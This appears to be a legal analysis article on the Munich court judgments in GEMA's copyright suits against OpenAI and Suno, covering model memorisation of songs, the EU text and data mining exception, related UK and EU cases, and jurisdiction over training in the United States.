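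In December 2025, the Hamburg Higher Regional Court interpreted the text and data mining exception broadly. It ruled against the photographer Robert Kneschke, who had sued the non-profit association LAION over a dataset of billions of image-text pairs. Henneberg sees a fundamental conflict with LG München I over the scope of the exception, although he notes that the Hamburg judges were considering how LAION compiled its dataset, not what a trained model contains. The two courts are closer on dataset preparation than he suggests, because LG München I cited the Hamburg ruling to support its view that the exception can cover copies made to prepare training data.

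## Does a trained model contain the songs?

If a model contains "Atemlos durch die Nacht", every copy of the model is also a copy of the song. GEMA can then object to the model itself, even if no user ever asks it for the song. If the model contains only general patterns, GEMA can still object to the copies the company made for training and to outputs that resemble the song, but not to the model. LG München I decided in both cases that the model contains the songs.

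The judges did not look inside either model. They inferred what it contains from what comes out of it:

1. The company trained its model on the song. Neither OpenAI nor Suno disputed this.
2. A simple prompt makes the model produce the song in recognisable form.
3. The match is too long and complex to be a coincidence, and the prompt did not supply it.
4. The song must therefore be fixed in the model's parameters.
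5. A physical fixation of a work counts as a copy if people can perceive the work from it, with technical help if necessary. The model is therefore a copy of the song.

Steps 1 to 4 are factual claims, and step 5 is a legal one. A company can admit that its model sometimes produces a song it was trained on and still deny that the model is a copy, which was roughly OpenAI's position.

### The lyrics test against OpenAI

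LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the OpenAI judgment, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. They included Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and "Atemlos", whose music GEMA later used in its case against Suno. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics by title, and sometimes for the chorus or a particular verse. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the lyrics had to come from the model.

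For some of these tests, the lawyers used custom agents, which are versions of the chatbot with standing instructions from the user. The instructions described the agent as an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. OpenAI argued that these instructions and the lawyers' repeated attempts had provoked the outputs, but describing a model as an expert on lyrics does not give it the words of "Männer".

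OpenAI submitted a riddle of thirteen small tasks to show that users can provoke an output. One task was to multiply six by six, and another was to give the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. Together, the answers produced two lines from the chorus of "Atemlos" and two from "36 Grad". The court agreed that users can provoke an output this way, but found that the riddle helped GEMA because it showed how much steering that takes, whereas GEMA's lawyers had only asked for the lyrics.

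OpenAI had a better argument in the errors. Nearly all the outputs differed from the original lyrics, and OpenAI called them hallucinations, meaning false or invented output, and not copies of training data. GEMA replied that the model had memorised the lyrics completely and that the errors came from the random choice of words afterwards. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random this choice is. It divides each token's score before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

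p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / (e^(z(1)/T) + e^(z(2)/T) + … + e^(z(n)/T))

With three possible tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a 67 per cent probability at a temperature of 1, rising to 87 per cent at 0.5 and falling to 51 per cent at 2. The chatbot can therefore print a wrong word even when the model gives the right one the highest score. GEMA's explanation is plausible for a few wrong words in an otherwise correct verse, but it does not prove that the model memorised every line without errors.

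The court did not need to go that far, because the outputs were clearly recognisable as the songs. It ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex.

Some of OpenAI's statements to the court also support the finding. OpenAI said that nobody can fully prevent a model from generating training data, because training cannot be reversed and current research offers no way to make a model unlearn a particular text. If a text leaves a trace that the model's developer cannot remove, it is hard to argue that the model learned only general facts about language from it.

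### Why the court called a memorised song a copy

EU law defines reproduction broadly, covering direct and indirect, temporary and permanent copies "by any means and in any form". Germany's Federal Court of Justice treats any physical fixation as a copy if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. A vinyl record meets this test although nobody can hear it without a record player.

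OpenAI objected that no identifiable set of data in its model embodies the lyrics. It said that each parameter reflects all the training data, and that the probability of a given sequence of words arises only when the model processes a prompt. OpenAI argued that with every earlier technology, someone could point to the data that represented the work, even if it was in fragments.

The court compared a trained model to two kinds of file. An MP3 leaves out much of the original sound and keeps what people can hear, but the EU's Court of Justice still treats it as a copy. A progressive JPEG, an image file that loads in stages, scatters the information about a picture across the file. A copy can therefore lose detail, and its parts can be stored in different places.

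An MP3 player works the same way for every song, adds nothing to the melody and plays the same sound each time, whereas a model needs a prompt and usually involves some chance. A printed score may be a closer comparison. It contains instructions rather than sound, and musicians follow them slightly differently each time, but it is still a copy of the composition.

The court left open how memorisation works in detail. In its view, the deciding factor is that the lyrics can be reproduced from the model, whether one says that the model stores them or, as OpenAI preferred, that its parameters reflect what it learned.

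The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, a model could in principle produce any text, including lyrics that nobody has written yet. The court avoided the absurd conclusion that the model contains all these texts by requiring that it can generate "statistically probable" sequences that recognisably reproduce the work. It did not specify how probable they must be. That would matter for a song that appears once in ten thousand attempts, but it hardly mattered for the nine lyrics, because simple questions were enough to get them and GEMA submitted further outputs for every song.

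### How the court applied this to music

The court could not simply repeat this reasoning for Suno, because its OpenAI judgment had defined memorisation as a "complete" adoption of training data in the parameters. Suno's process discards detail by design when it turns a recording into tokens, so a complete copy of the recording was unlikely.

In the Suno judgment, LG München I kept the word "complete" but changed its meaning. It now means that the model has adopted some of the work's content as well as information about it, such as patterns and correlations. The model does not have to contain the whole song or match it exactly. The court had also written that OpenAI's model adopted the lyrics "completely" into its parameters, but it left out "completely" in the matching sentence about Suno.

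This change is reasonable, because the law never required an exact copy and people can hardly hear the details that Suno discards. But the change makes the finding depend more on musical judgement. The judges had to decide whether they recognised the protected melody or only the general sound of 1980s synth pop, whereas anyone can count the matching words in lyrics.

The court also adjusted its test for the prompts. It had looked for simple prompts and a sufficiently long text in the case of lyrics, but for music it looked for simple, open-ended prompts and a sufficiently complex output. The addition of "open-ended" matters because GEMA's prompts to Suno were much longer than its questions to ChatGPT.

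### GEMA's 338 prompts as an experiment

GEMA's prompts contained lyrics, a title and a style, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. At two recordings per prompt, the 338 prompts would have produced 676 recordings, from which GEMA chose one for each song.

| Song | Style entered | Prompts | Recordings, at two per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager | 176 | 352 |
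| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" | Latino Pop | 4 | 8 |

Choosing the most striking recording makes a coincidence only slightly more likely. Suppose a melody uses the seven notes of a scale, each equally likely. There are 343 possible sequences of three notes, so GEMA's 352 recordings for "Atemlos" would be about enough to match the first three notes by chance. But there are about 80 quadrillion possible sequences of twenty notes. Real melodies are more predictable than this, so chance would match more than three notes, but it would not produce a verse and a chorus.

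The selection is therefore a weak objection to the finding that the model contains these six songs. Suno did not argue that the outputs were a coincidence.

The number of prompts is also weak evidence of how hard it was to get a match. GEMA may have needed 176 attempts to get a good match for "Atemlos", or it may have got one early and continued in order to collect more. "Mambo No. 5" is the clearest case, since there were only eight recordings to choose from.

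The selection matters more for estimating how often the model reproduces a song. One recording out of 352 could come from a model that produces "Atemlos" nearly every time or from one that almost never does. LG München I considered one output per song sufficient because the same prompt always leads to the same probabilities.

That argument shows only that the probabilities are fixed, not that they are high for the song in question, so it proves less than the court suggests. The match itself is better evidence, because a melody that was extremely improbable under the model would not have turned up in a few hundred recordings.

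The court set aside GEMA's other 3,441 prompts as irrelevant, which is fair for a decision about six songs. But estimating how much of the repertoire Suno's model has memorised would require knowing how many songs GEMA tried to reproduce and how many it could not.

A control group would have made the experiment more convincing. GEMA could have entered the lyrics of songs that Suno had never trained on, such as unreleased songs with finished melodies, and checked how closely the output resembled the real music. If the resemblance was just as close, the lyrics would explain GEMA's original results, but if it was much weaker, only training could explain them. The court instead decided between these explanations by reasoning about how lyrics and music relate.

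### Whether the lyrics determine the music

Suno argued that its outputs resembled the original songs largely because of the prompts. It said that the number of syllables, the stresses and the characters in a lyric dictate its rhythm and the contour of its melody, and that adding the title and genre narrows the range of possible songs so far that a resemblance naturally follows.

GEMA replied that lyrics shape only the stress of the syllables. The court accepted that music has to suit its words, so that a stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat, and that this can affect how long some notes last. But the words do not determine the pitches, the intervals between them, the chords, the time signature or the speed. A composer can set the same text as a slow ballad or a fast dance song.

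The same lyrics can be set to different melodies, which supports the court. Franz Schubert and Carl Loewe both set Goethe's poem "Erlkönig" to music, and their melodies are easy to tell apart. The genres that GEMA entered don't narrow down the melody much either, since thousands of Schlager songs have different tunes.

Suno's objection still has some force for rhythm, because the lyrics in the prompt may explain why an output shares only the rhythm of the sung words with the original. The objection is much weaker for melody and harmony, which the prompt did not contain. If the notes come neither from the prompt nor from chance, they can only come from the model's parameters.

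Suno could point out that the nonsense lyrics of Roh and colleagues had the same cadence as the originals, which fits its view that cadence shapes melody. But many melodies fit that cadence, and the model produced the one it had been trained on.

### Whether the parameters have enough room

Suno argued that its parameters could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data. LG München I called this irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the model stores all of the data.

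The arithmetic supports the court. Suno trained on millions of recordings, and 1 per cent of even one million is 10,000, so a model with room for far fewer recordings than that could still contain six songs.

Suno's figure is also weak evidence about compositions. GEMA's rights cover the composition, which takes up much less space than a recording. A melody of 300 notes needs about 450 bytes, at 12 bits per note for pitch and length. A three-minute MP3 of modest quality needs nearly 3 megabytes, more than 6,000 times as much. If Suno measured its training data by the size of the audio files, a model with room for a small fraction of 1 per cent of that data could in theory hold a great many melodies. This does not show that the model holds them, because its parameters also have to hold everything else it needs to make music.

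Suno also asked why its model would have stored these six songs in particular. The court replied that GEMA did not have to explain this. The likely explanation is repetition. Researchers suspect that models memorise mainly what appears many times in their training data, and hits probably do.

In the OpenAI case, GEMA claimed that memorisation affects at least 1 per cent of the training data, while OpenAI called the reproduction of training data a "rare bug". These descriptions are partly compatible, because 1 per cent would seem rare to a user but would still be a very large number of texts in a dataset the size of OpenAI's.

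### Whether similar output proves storage

Suno distinguished memorisation, which is a state of the model, from what it called memorisation effects, which are outputs that merely resemble certain training data. It argued that such effects do not prove memorisation. GEMA replied that researchers do not use the term "memorisation effects". This is a weak reply, because a distinction can be useful even if it is new.

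The distinction would help Suno if something other than memorisation could explain the outputs. Suno suggested that similarity might result from the path the model happens to take through its probabilities when generating a song. But the parameters determine these probabilities. If they lead the model from the lyrics of "Big in Japan" to its melody, they must contain information about that melody.

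GEMA also wanted the court to treat the outputs as prima facie evidence that the songs were in the model, which would have left Suno to show that something unusual had happened. Suno denied that general experience supports any inference from a model's output to its parameters. Instead of relying on prima facie evidence, the court compared the originals with the outputs and said it was convinced that the model contained the songs. This makes the finding stronger, but also more dependent on how these judges weighed the evidence.

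Suno argued that the law requires a copy to be precisely identifiable, regardless of how someone uses it. It said that nobody can recognise "Rasputin" by inspecting the parameters, and that no "parameter player" exists to turn them into sound. The court replied that Suno's own generator does this, and that a user needs only a device with a screen and a simple prompt.

Suno based its demand for precision on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about the taste of a spreadable cheese. That court had refused the taste copyright protection because taste is subjective and nobody can identify it precisely. LG München I pointed out that its own case was about music, not cheese, and that the rule decides whether something is a work, not whether someone has copied it.

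The court was less convincing in answering Suno's argument that a copy requires a stable, addressable storage state that gives the same result every time. It said that the model has such a state and that anyone with full access to the parameters could reach it repeatedly, but it did not point to anyone who had extracted one of the six songs this way. Its ruling did not depend on such evidence, because it held that the law does not require a copy to be repeatable. The German statute mentions repeatable playback only because lawmakers in 1965 wanted to make clear that records, tapes and films count as copies.

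### How researchers measure memorisation

The Munich court compared training data with outputs, one of the two main methods it found in the research. The other works without access to the training data and measures how certain the model is of what it produces. One such measure is perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−(ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)) / N)

N is the number of tokens in a passage, and p(1) to p(N) are the probabilities the model gave each token. If the model gives every token a probability of 10 per cent, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. At 99 per cent, the perplexity is about 1.01, so the model is almost certain of what comes next. Such certainty over a long and unusual passage suggests the model has memorised it.

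Small differences in the probability of each token have a large effect over a long passage. If a model has a 99 per cent chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting 100 in a row right is about 37 per cent. At 90 per cent, it is about 1 in 38,000. GEMA argued that the probabilities for memorised lyrics are often close to 100 per cent, which would explain why ChatGPT kept producing them even though it chooses tokens partly at random.

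An exact match is a much harder standard to meet for audio. Ten seconds of music consist of 200 to 1,000 slices. Even if a model had a 99 per cent chance of reproducing each slice exactly, its chance of reproducing all of them would be about 13 per cent for 200 slices and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. But many different sequences sound nearly the same to a listener, so a test for exact matches would miss most of the copying that matters to a songwriter.

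LG München I noted that researchers have used different standards for different kinds of model. Some studies of language models look for identical text. For image generators, the pixels of the output and the original need only be very similar. The court took this standard from a 2025 essay by Nicholas Carlini on what can and cannot be learned about copyright from his research. Suno had submitted the essay, although GEMA relied on Carlini's earlier work.

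For music, Roh and colleagues compared outputs with originals using human judges and software that scores the similarity of melody, rhythm, harmony, identity and style. They found Suno's model especially prone to reproducing songs. Separate scores are useful for a copyright case because anyone is free to use a style, though perhaps not a melody, so a high score for style alone would be weak evidence of copying.

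Other research the court cited covers computer code and books. Cooper and colleagues (2025) extracted memorised pieces of copyrighted books from open-weight language models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, which makes it much easier to measure what the models have memorised. Suno's parameters are not public, so GEMA could test only the finished product.

Measurements of this kind could have shown the Munich judges how strongly the model favours each of the six melodies and whether the same is true of less famous songs. An expert with access to Suno's model could have tried to make these measurements, but the court refused Suno's request for an expert. The court had enough evidence to decide that the songs were in the model, but much less evidence of how firmly the model holds them. That matters if a higher court asks how probable a song must be before a model counts as containing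 it.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

On 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London ruled on a similar question about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Getty Images claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" of its pictures. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim, holding that the model's weights, or parameters, "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

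The two courts heard different arguments, although this ruling appears to flatly contradict Munich's. Getty had dropped its main claim about training for jurisdictional reasons, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. That left a claim for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that already exist. Getty argued that the model was such a copy and that Stability had imported it into Britain.

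Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making its weights would have infringed copyright. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty did not argue that the model stores Getty's pictures. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether particular photographs could be recovered from the model, which is what GEMA set out to prove for its songs.

The judge accepted Getty's argument that an "article" under the British statute can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so a model can in principle be an infringing copy. But it must contain a reproduction of the work, and exposing the weights to infringing copies during training is not enough, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. The Munich court would probably agree with that last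 point, since it also requires more than training on a work.

The two courts differ mainly in how they describe a model. The English judge called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". OpenAI described its parameters in much the same way, but the Munich court replied that the description does not matter if the model outputs the lyrics. If an English judge heard GEMA's six recordings, she might still find that the weights hold only patterns, but she would have to explain where the melodies came from.

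Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. Stability did not get permission to appeal a separate finding that it had infringed Getty's trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, published in the week of the hearing.

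If Getty's original argument succeeds there, English law could become stricter than the Munich judgments. A model might then be an infringing copy because of how its developer trained it, and a rights holder would not need to show that it can reproduce a song. If Getty loses, the question of how English law treats a model proven to have memorised works would remain open, because Getty did not argue that the model stores its works.

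German courts, unlike British ones, must still follow the EU's Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on what "reproduction" means. GEMA asked the Munich judges to refer the OpenAI case to that court, but they decided it themselves. In a separate case, an adviser to the EU court has suggested that Google could be liable for responses by its Gemini model that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such a judgment would help GEMA with claims about outputs, but a court can hold a company liable for what its model produces without deciding that the model contains a copy.

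## Does the European text and data mining exception cover training?

A company whose model contains a copy of a song can still win if the law permits that copy. Suno relied on the text and data mining exception in section 44b, Germany's version of Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Companies can use the exception for commercial purposes without paying authors.

The exception has four conditions:

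1. The company copies the work in order to analyse it automatically.
2. It has lawful access to the work.
3. It deletes the copy once the analysis no longer requires it.
4. The rights holder has not validly reserved the right to this use.

A company that fails one of these cannot rely on the exception, even if it meets the other three.

This test did not apply to much of the copying in the two Munich cases. According to Conventus Law's summary of the Suno case, the court prohibited four acts and applied American law to one of them, the copying for training in the United States. The German exception therefore mattered mainly for the copy of the model on servers in Germany. The orders against OpenAI cover the lyrics in its models and in the chatbot's answers, but not the files it had trained on. The judges explained how the exception applies to collecting training data as part of their reasoning,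 not to decide one of GEMA's claims.

### Copying for automated analysis

The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital material to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. It does not limit what a company may do with the information. Much of what Suno did to "Daddy Cool" to train its model fits this definition.

Suno denied that its parameters were copies. It argued that even if they were, section 44b would cover them, because nothing in the section's wording, structure or purpose distinguishes copying during training from copying afterwards. GEMA replied that a copy left in the model is not used for any further analysis.

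GEMA has the better argument here. The exception permits copies made for the purpose of analysis. A musicologist measuring the tempo of a thousand songs needs the recordings while she measures them, but nobody should be able to play the songs from her finished table. Suno could call memorisation an unwanted by-product of the analysis, and it probably is, but copies produced that way are not made for the purpose of analysis.

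According to a headnote that legal editors added to the published text of the OpenAI judgment, the exception covers copies made while compiling the training data but not copies made while training the model, because the training copies do more than prepare an analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets the judgment more permissively, as confirming that the exception allows training as long as the model memorises nothing.

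These two readings lead to the same result for the parameters, because if a model has memorised nothing, its parameters contain no copy that a company would have to justify. The readings could differ on the temporary copies that computers make each time they load the training data. Under the headnote's wording, a company might need permission for those copies even if the finished model contained no songs.

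In the Suno judgment, the court accepted Open Future's principle but made it much less useful in practice by ruling that the exception does not cover training on protected works as long as developers cannot prevent memorisation. If OpenAI is right that no developer can fully prevent it, a company may compile a dataset of songs for free but may not train a music generator on it until researchers solve the problem.

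*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post about the OpenAI judgment, objects that the court undermined the purpose of the exception. It overstates the ruling when it says that the mere possibility of reconstructing a work from the parameters was enough for an infringement. Simple questions had produced the lyrics in the case, and the court required the output to be statistically probable. The objection about the exception's purpose is stronger, because a right to collect training data is of little use to a company that may not train on it.

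Software that recognises a song's genre or transcribes its notes also learns from recordings, but it has no reason to reproduce them for users. If such a model memorises none of them, the exception could still allow developers to train it without a licence under the Munich court's reasoning. GEMA sells its PLAI dataset for tools of this kind, so the exception could give developers an alternative to buying it.

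### The Hamburg decision on LAION

On 10 December 2025, the Hamburg Higher Regional Court held that the exception covered a download made at a stage before training (case 5 U 104/24). LAION had downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke so that software could check whether the picture matched its description. LAION's dataset contains links and descriptions but not the pictures.

The Munich judges took a similar view of dataset preparation to the Hamburg judges, who did not have to consider a trained model. Because the two decisions concern different acts, a company could win over its dataset under the Hamburg decision and still lose over its model under the Munich one.

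The Hamburg and Munich rulings could still conflict later. The Hamburg court regarded comparing a picture with its description as analysis, and a developer could argue that training is simply a longer analysis of the same material. A court that accepted this argument would still have to decide how to treat works that remain in the model. It might excuse them as an unavoidable result of lawful analysis, a conclusion the Munich court rejected.

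### Lawful access to the YouTube recordings

Suno had lawful access to "Daddy Cool" in one sense, because anyone can listen to it on YouTube for free. But Suno bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher to get the file, and GEMA argued that works obtained this way are not lawfully accessible.

Suno answered a similar accusation under American law, which distinguishes between protection against access and protection against copying. It argued that the cipher only prevents copying, since anyone can play the songs on YouTube. That distinction does not help much with a rule about copying, because analysing a recording by machine requires the file, and permission to listen to a stream does not include permission to take the file.

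The Freelance reports that the Munich court found Suno had no lawful access because it had circumvented the download restrictions. This ground is separate from memorisation and in one respect broader, because it does not depend on whether the model can reproduce a song. It would apply equally to an obscure album track that Suno had taken in the same way. But since Suno did its copying in the United States, GEMA cannot use this ground alone to challenge the whole dataset under German law.

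The court found Suno's access unlawful because Suno had bypassed a technical barrier. If a website's written ban on downloading were enough to make access unlawful, rights holders would hardly need the separate rule on reservations. The court's narrower reason keeps the requirement of lawful access distinct from that rule.

OpenAI is in a better position on this point. According to the undisputed facts in the 2025 LG München I judgment, OpenAI's training data contained texts from publicly accessible websites, and those facts include no comparable circumvention. A court might still have to examine where the lyrics came from, because a publicly accessible website can publish lyrics without permission.

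### Deleting the copies

The third condition received less attention, although it is a problem for both companies. GEMA argued that section 44b can never justify a permanent copy. A company can delete a recording from its servers when training ends, but a memorised song stays in the model for as long as the model exists. OpenAI says it cannot make a model unlearn a text, so discarding the model is probably the only way it could be sure of removing "Männer".

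The deletion condition is harder to apply to datasets. Suno kept backups of its training data, and a company that plans to train a new model every year could say that it still needs the old files for analysis. If a court accepted that argument, the company could keep the files for as long as it continued to train new models. Suno appears to have made its backups as part of its training in the United States, so the German condition was not decisive for them.

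### The dispute over reservations

The reservation matters most for GEMA's licences because a rights holder who validly reserves its rights can demand a licence for training, even if the exception would otherwise cover it. For the millions of songs that no model has memorised, GEMA's claim to payment under European law may depend almost entirely on whether its reservation was valid.

GEMA relied on its own notice and on three measures by YouTube. YouTube's robots.txt file lists the pages that automated programs should avoid, and its terms of use forbid automated collection. The third measure was the rolling cipher, which GEMA considered a machine-readable objection in itself. GEMA also said that it requires its licensees to declare a reservation.

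Suno disputed each of these. It said that GEMA's notice was not machine-readable, and that a program collecting songs would not find it on GEMA's website or be able to connect it with a particular work. It submitted screenshots of the songs' YouTube pages, which it said contained no reservation. It also argued that YouTube, as the holder of a non-exclusive licence, could not reserve rights that belong to others, and that the GEMA tariff cited against it covers only livestreams and scheduled streams.

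The dates matter because a reservation can bind a company only if it exists when the company copies the work. The two judgments contain these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | GEMA's members change the standard contract so that it can declare reservations for them |
| 2023 | GEMA's terms for online music oblige licensees to declare a reservation |
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | Suno collects the data for the six songs from YouTube, by its own account |
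| 19 December 2023 | GEMA writes to OpenAI's parent company about the reservation on its website |
| 2024 | The reservation appears in the legal notice on GEMA's website, after an earlier declaration elsewhere on the site |
| June 2025 | Until at least this date, according to Suno, YouTube's robots.txt had no command blocking its file download path |

Suno's argument about robots.txt is good if the missing command was the only one that applied to the songs, but the omission would not matter if other commands already blocked the pages Suno's software visited. Its argument about YouTube's authority is weaker if GEMA's terms bound YouTube, because GEMA would then have arranged for YouTube, its licensee, to object on its behalf.

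GEMA's letter to OpenAI shows that someone at the company could have known of the reservation. But it came nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the two models in the case, so it could not have changed that model's original training. A letter to a head office is also not a machine-readable reservation.

GEMA's own notice has a practical weakness, because nothing directs a program that collects a song from YouTube to the legal notice on GEMA's website. To find it, the program would need a database that links the recording to the composition and the composition to GEMA. GEMA has a database of works, so this is not impossible.

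The Hamburg decision shows how strictly a court may treat such notices. The website from which LAION took Kneschke's photograph prohibited automated downloads in ordinary English. The court did not consider this machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. A notice that software could not reliably interpret in 2021 might qualify a few years later, and a company that sells a language model would find it hard to argue that its software cannot understand it.

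The parties also disagreed about the burden of proof. GEMA wanted Suno to prove that nobody had declared a reservation, or at least to explain where it had found each work, who had published it there and whether that source carried an objection. Suno wanted GEMA to prove that a machine-readable reservation existed for each song at the time of copying. Each side has part of the evidence, since Suno knows when and where its software took the files and GEMA knows what it agreed with YouTube.

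OpenAI and Suno would have lost in Munich on the copies in their models even if every reservation had been invalid, because the court held in both cases that the exception does not cover memorised works. Suno had also failed the exception's test of lawful access.

### Why the AI Act did not help Suno

Suno bases its AI Act argument on Article 53, which requires a copyright policy and a published training summary. According to LG München I, Suno claimed that the duty to have a copyright policy defines the scope of the exception and that publishing the summary makes a licence unnecessary.

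The court answered that the summary exists to help rights holders enforce their rights. Complying with the AI Act therefore does not replace permission under copyright law.

The copyright policy must also provide for finding and respecting reservations, and Suno's argument was stronger on this point. Requiring AI developers to look for objections to text and data mining would make little sense if the exception never applied to training. But the same duty undermines Suno's conclusion, because a developer who finds a valid objection needs permission. Under the Act, providers are also expected to look for reservations with state-of-the-art technology, which supports GEMA's argument that they should be able to read more than one standard file.

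The timing does not help Suno either, because the duties in Article 53 began to apply in August 2025, more than a year after Suno says it finished collecting the six songs.

### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on whether the exception covers training, but a Hungarian case gives it the chance. Like Company, which runs several web portals in Hungary, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, alleging that Google trained on its press articles and reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. On 10 March 2025, the Budapest court decided to refer the case, according to the Court of Justice's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025).

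In case C-250/25, the Hungarian judges asked whether training involves copying that the publisher can control, and whether the exception permits it. They also asked whether the chatbot's answers reproduce the articles, and whether they make them available to the public. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, saw this as a potential landmark case in which the court could define the conditions for lawful training.

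The court's Grand Chamber heard the case on 10 March 2026, a day after the Suno hearing in Munich. The European Commission and several member states also took part, according to Google's law firm, Hengeler Mueller (2026). Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges but does not decide the case, delivered his opinion on 3 November.

Szpunar recommended that the court not answer the questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The publisher also relies on a special right for press publishers that covers only online use of their publications, and he does not consider training an online use. But he added that the exception generally permits training on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

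This helps AI companies, though it helps Suno less. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits that Szpunar attached. Developers may not use obviously illegal sources or circumvent technical protection, and they must respect machine-readable reservations. Suno circumvented YouTube's protection, so it would probably breach the first limit even if a court took a generous view of training.

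Szpunar's approach to reservations could help GEMA. He accepts robots.txt as a usual way to object, and would accept terms of use if current software can reliably interpret them. YouTube's terms might therefore count, but GEMA would have to show what such software could do when Suno copied the songs in 2023 and 2024. Szpunar also says rights holders can use the AI Act's summary of training content to check whether developers respected their objections, which fits the Munich court's view of the summary's purpose.

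The opinion also considers the three-step test, under which a copyright exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder's legitimate interests. GEMA could argue that selling training licences has become part of the normal exploitation of music. But Szpunar (2026) concluded in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that the test does not require a narrower reading of the text and data mining exception. He warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

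Szpunar was stricter about the chatbot's answers. Gemini can search the web while it prepares an answer. He thinks this can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets an article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. He would hold the provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective precautions.

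GEMA's tests did not involve web searches, so even a judgment that followed Szpunar on every point might decide little about songs fixed in a model's parameters.

The judges are still considering the case, and the opinion does not bind them. If they follow it and leave the training questions unanswered, another court will have to ask them again. A court hearing the appeals in GEMA's cases could do so.

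## Can a Munich court rule on training in the United States?

Suno copied the six songs and trained its model on them in the United States, where the European exception does not apply. GEMA asked the Munich court to prohibit this copying under American law, a claim it had not made against OpenAI. The judges ruled that they had jurisdiction over conduct abroad and that American law did not allow the copying.

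### How a rule about travelling organisers reached Suno

Germany has no statute on when its courts may hear claims against companies from outside the EU. Under a principle lawyers call dual functionality, judges instead apply the rules that decide which German town a case belongs in, so a court with local jurisdiction normally has international jurisdiction too.

For claims by collecting societies, the local rule is section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act. LG München I applied it in four steps:

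1. Subsection 1 gives exclusive jurisdiction to the court where the infringement took place or where the infringer has its seat.
2. Suno offers its generator throughout Germany, so GEMA could sue in Munich over the model on German servers and its output. Suno did not dispute this.
3. Under subsection 2, if different courts have jurisdiction over several disputes with the same infringer, the society can bring all its claims in one of them.
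4. Subsection 2 also works internationally, so GEMA could add its claims about the American training to its German ones.

The rule dates from the 1960s. Courts in Berlin had let the collecting society sue where it was based over unlicensed performances, which was hard on event organisers elsewhere. Lawmakers moved these cases to the place of the infringement. They also let the society combine its claims against an organiser who travelled from town to town, because it would otherwise have had to sue in one court after another.

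Lawmakers therefore wanted both to spare defendants from travelling and to help the society. The Munich judges relied mainly on the aim of helping the society. They noted that the text does not mention travelling organisers and that the infringements need not be similar, as long as the infringer is the same.

Suno objected that subsection 2 lets a society choose between courts only when Germany already has international jurisdiction. The court replied that nothing in the wording requires every infringement to have happened in Germany. Suno's argument is stronger, because a German statute can distribute cases among Munich, Hamburg and Berlin but cannot give a court in Boston jurisdiction. If no German court has jurisdiction over the American training under subsection 1, it is unclear which "different courts" GEMA was choosing between.

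Lutzi (2026), in *Muscles from Munich?*, raised a related doubt the day after the hearing, which was that the training may have had only one place of infringement, whereas the travelling showmen had many. He thought the output in Germany might solve this, because subsection 2 refers to disputes with the same infringer and not to one kind of infringement.

Suno also argued that the court's reading violated international law. The judges distinguished a state's powers to make rules, decide cases and enforce judgments. They said that only enforcement is strictly limited to the state's own territory, while the other two powers need a genuine link to the state. They found this link in the protective principle, which they described as concerning threats to a state's important legal interests. Making it easier for GEMA to sue seems a modest interest by that standard.

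The court's fallback argument is more convincing. Even if German law required a closer connection to Germany, this dispute would have one, because GEMA has its seat there and mostly represents German authors in this case, and the American copying is closely connected to the alleged infringements in Germany.

Two of Suno's other objections were weaker. It argued that copyright is territorial, but that principle determines which country's law applies, not which court may hear the case. It also argued that courts should interpret exceptions to the rule that defendants are sued in their home courts narrowly, but the judges found no such general principle in the rulings it cited. One of these, from 1965, established only that a party can appeal on the ground that a court wrongly assumed international jurisdiction. Suno may be able to rely on that ruling in an appeal.

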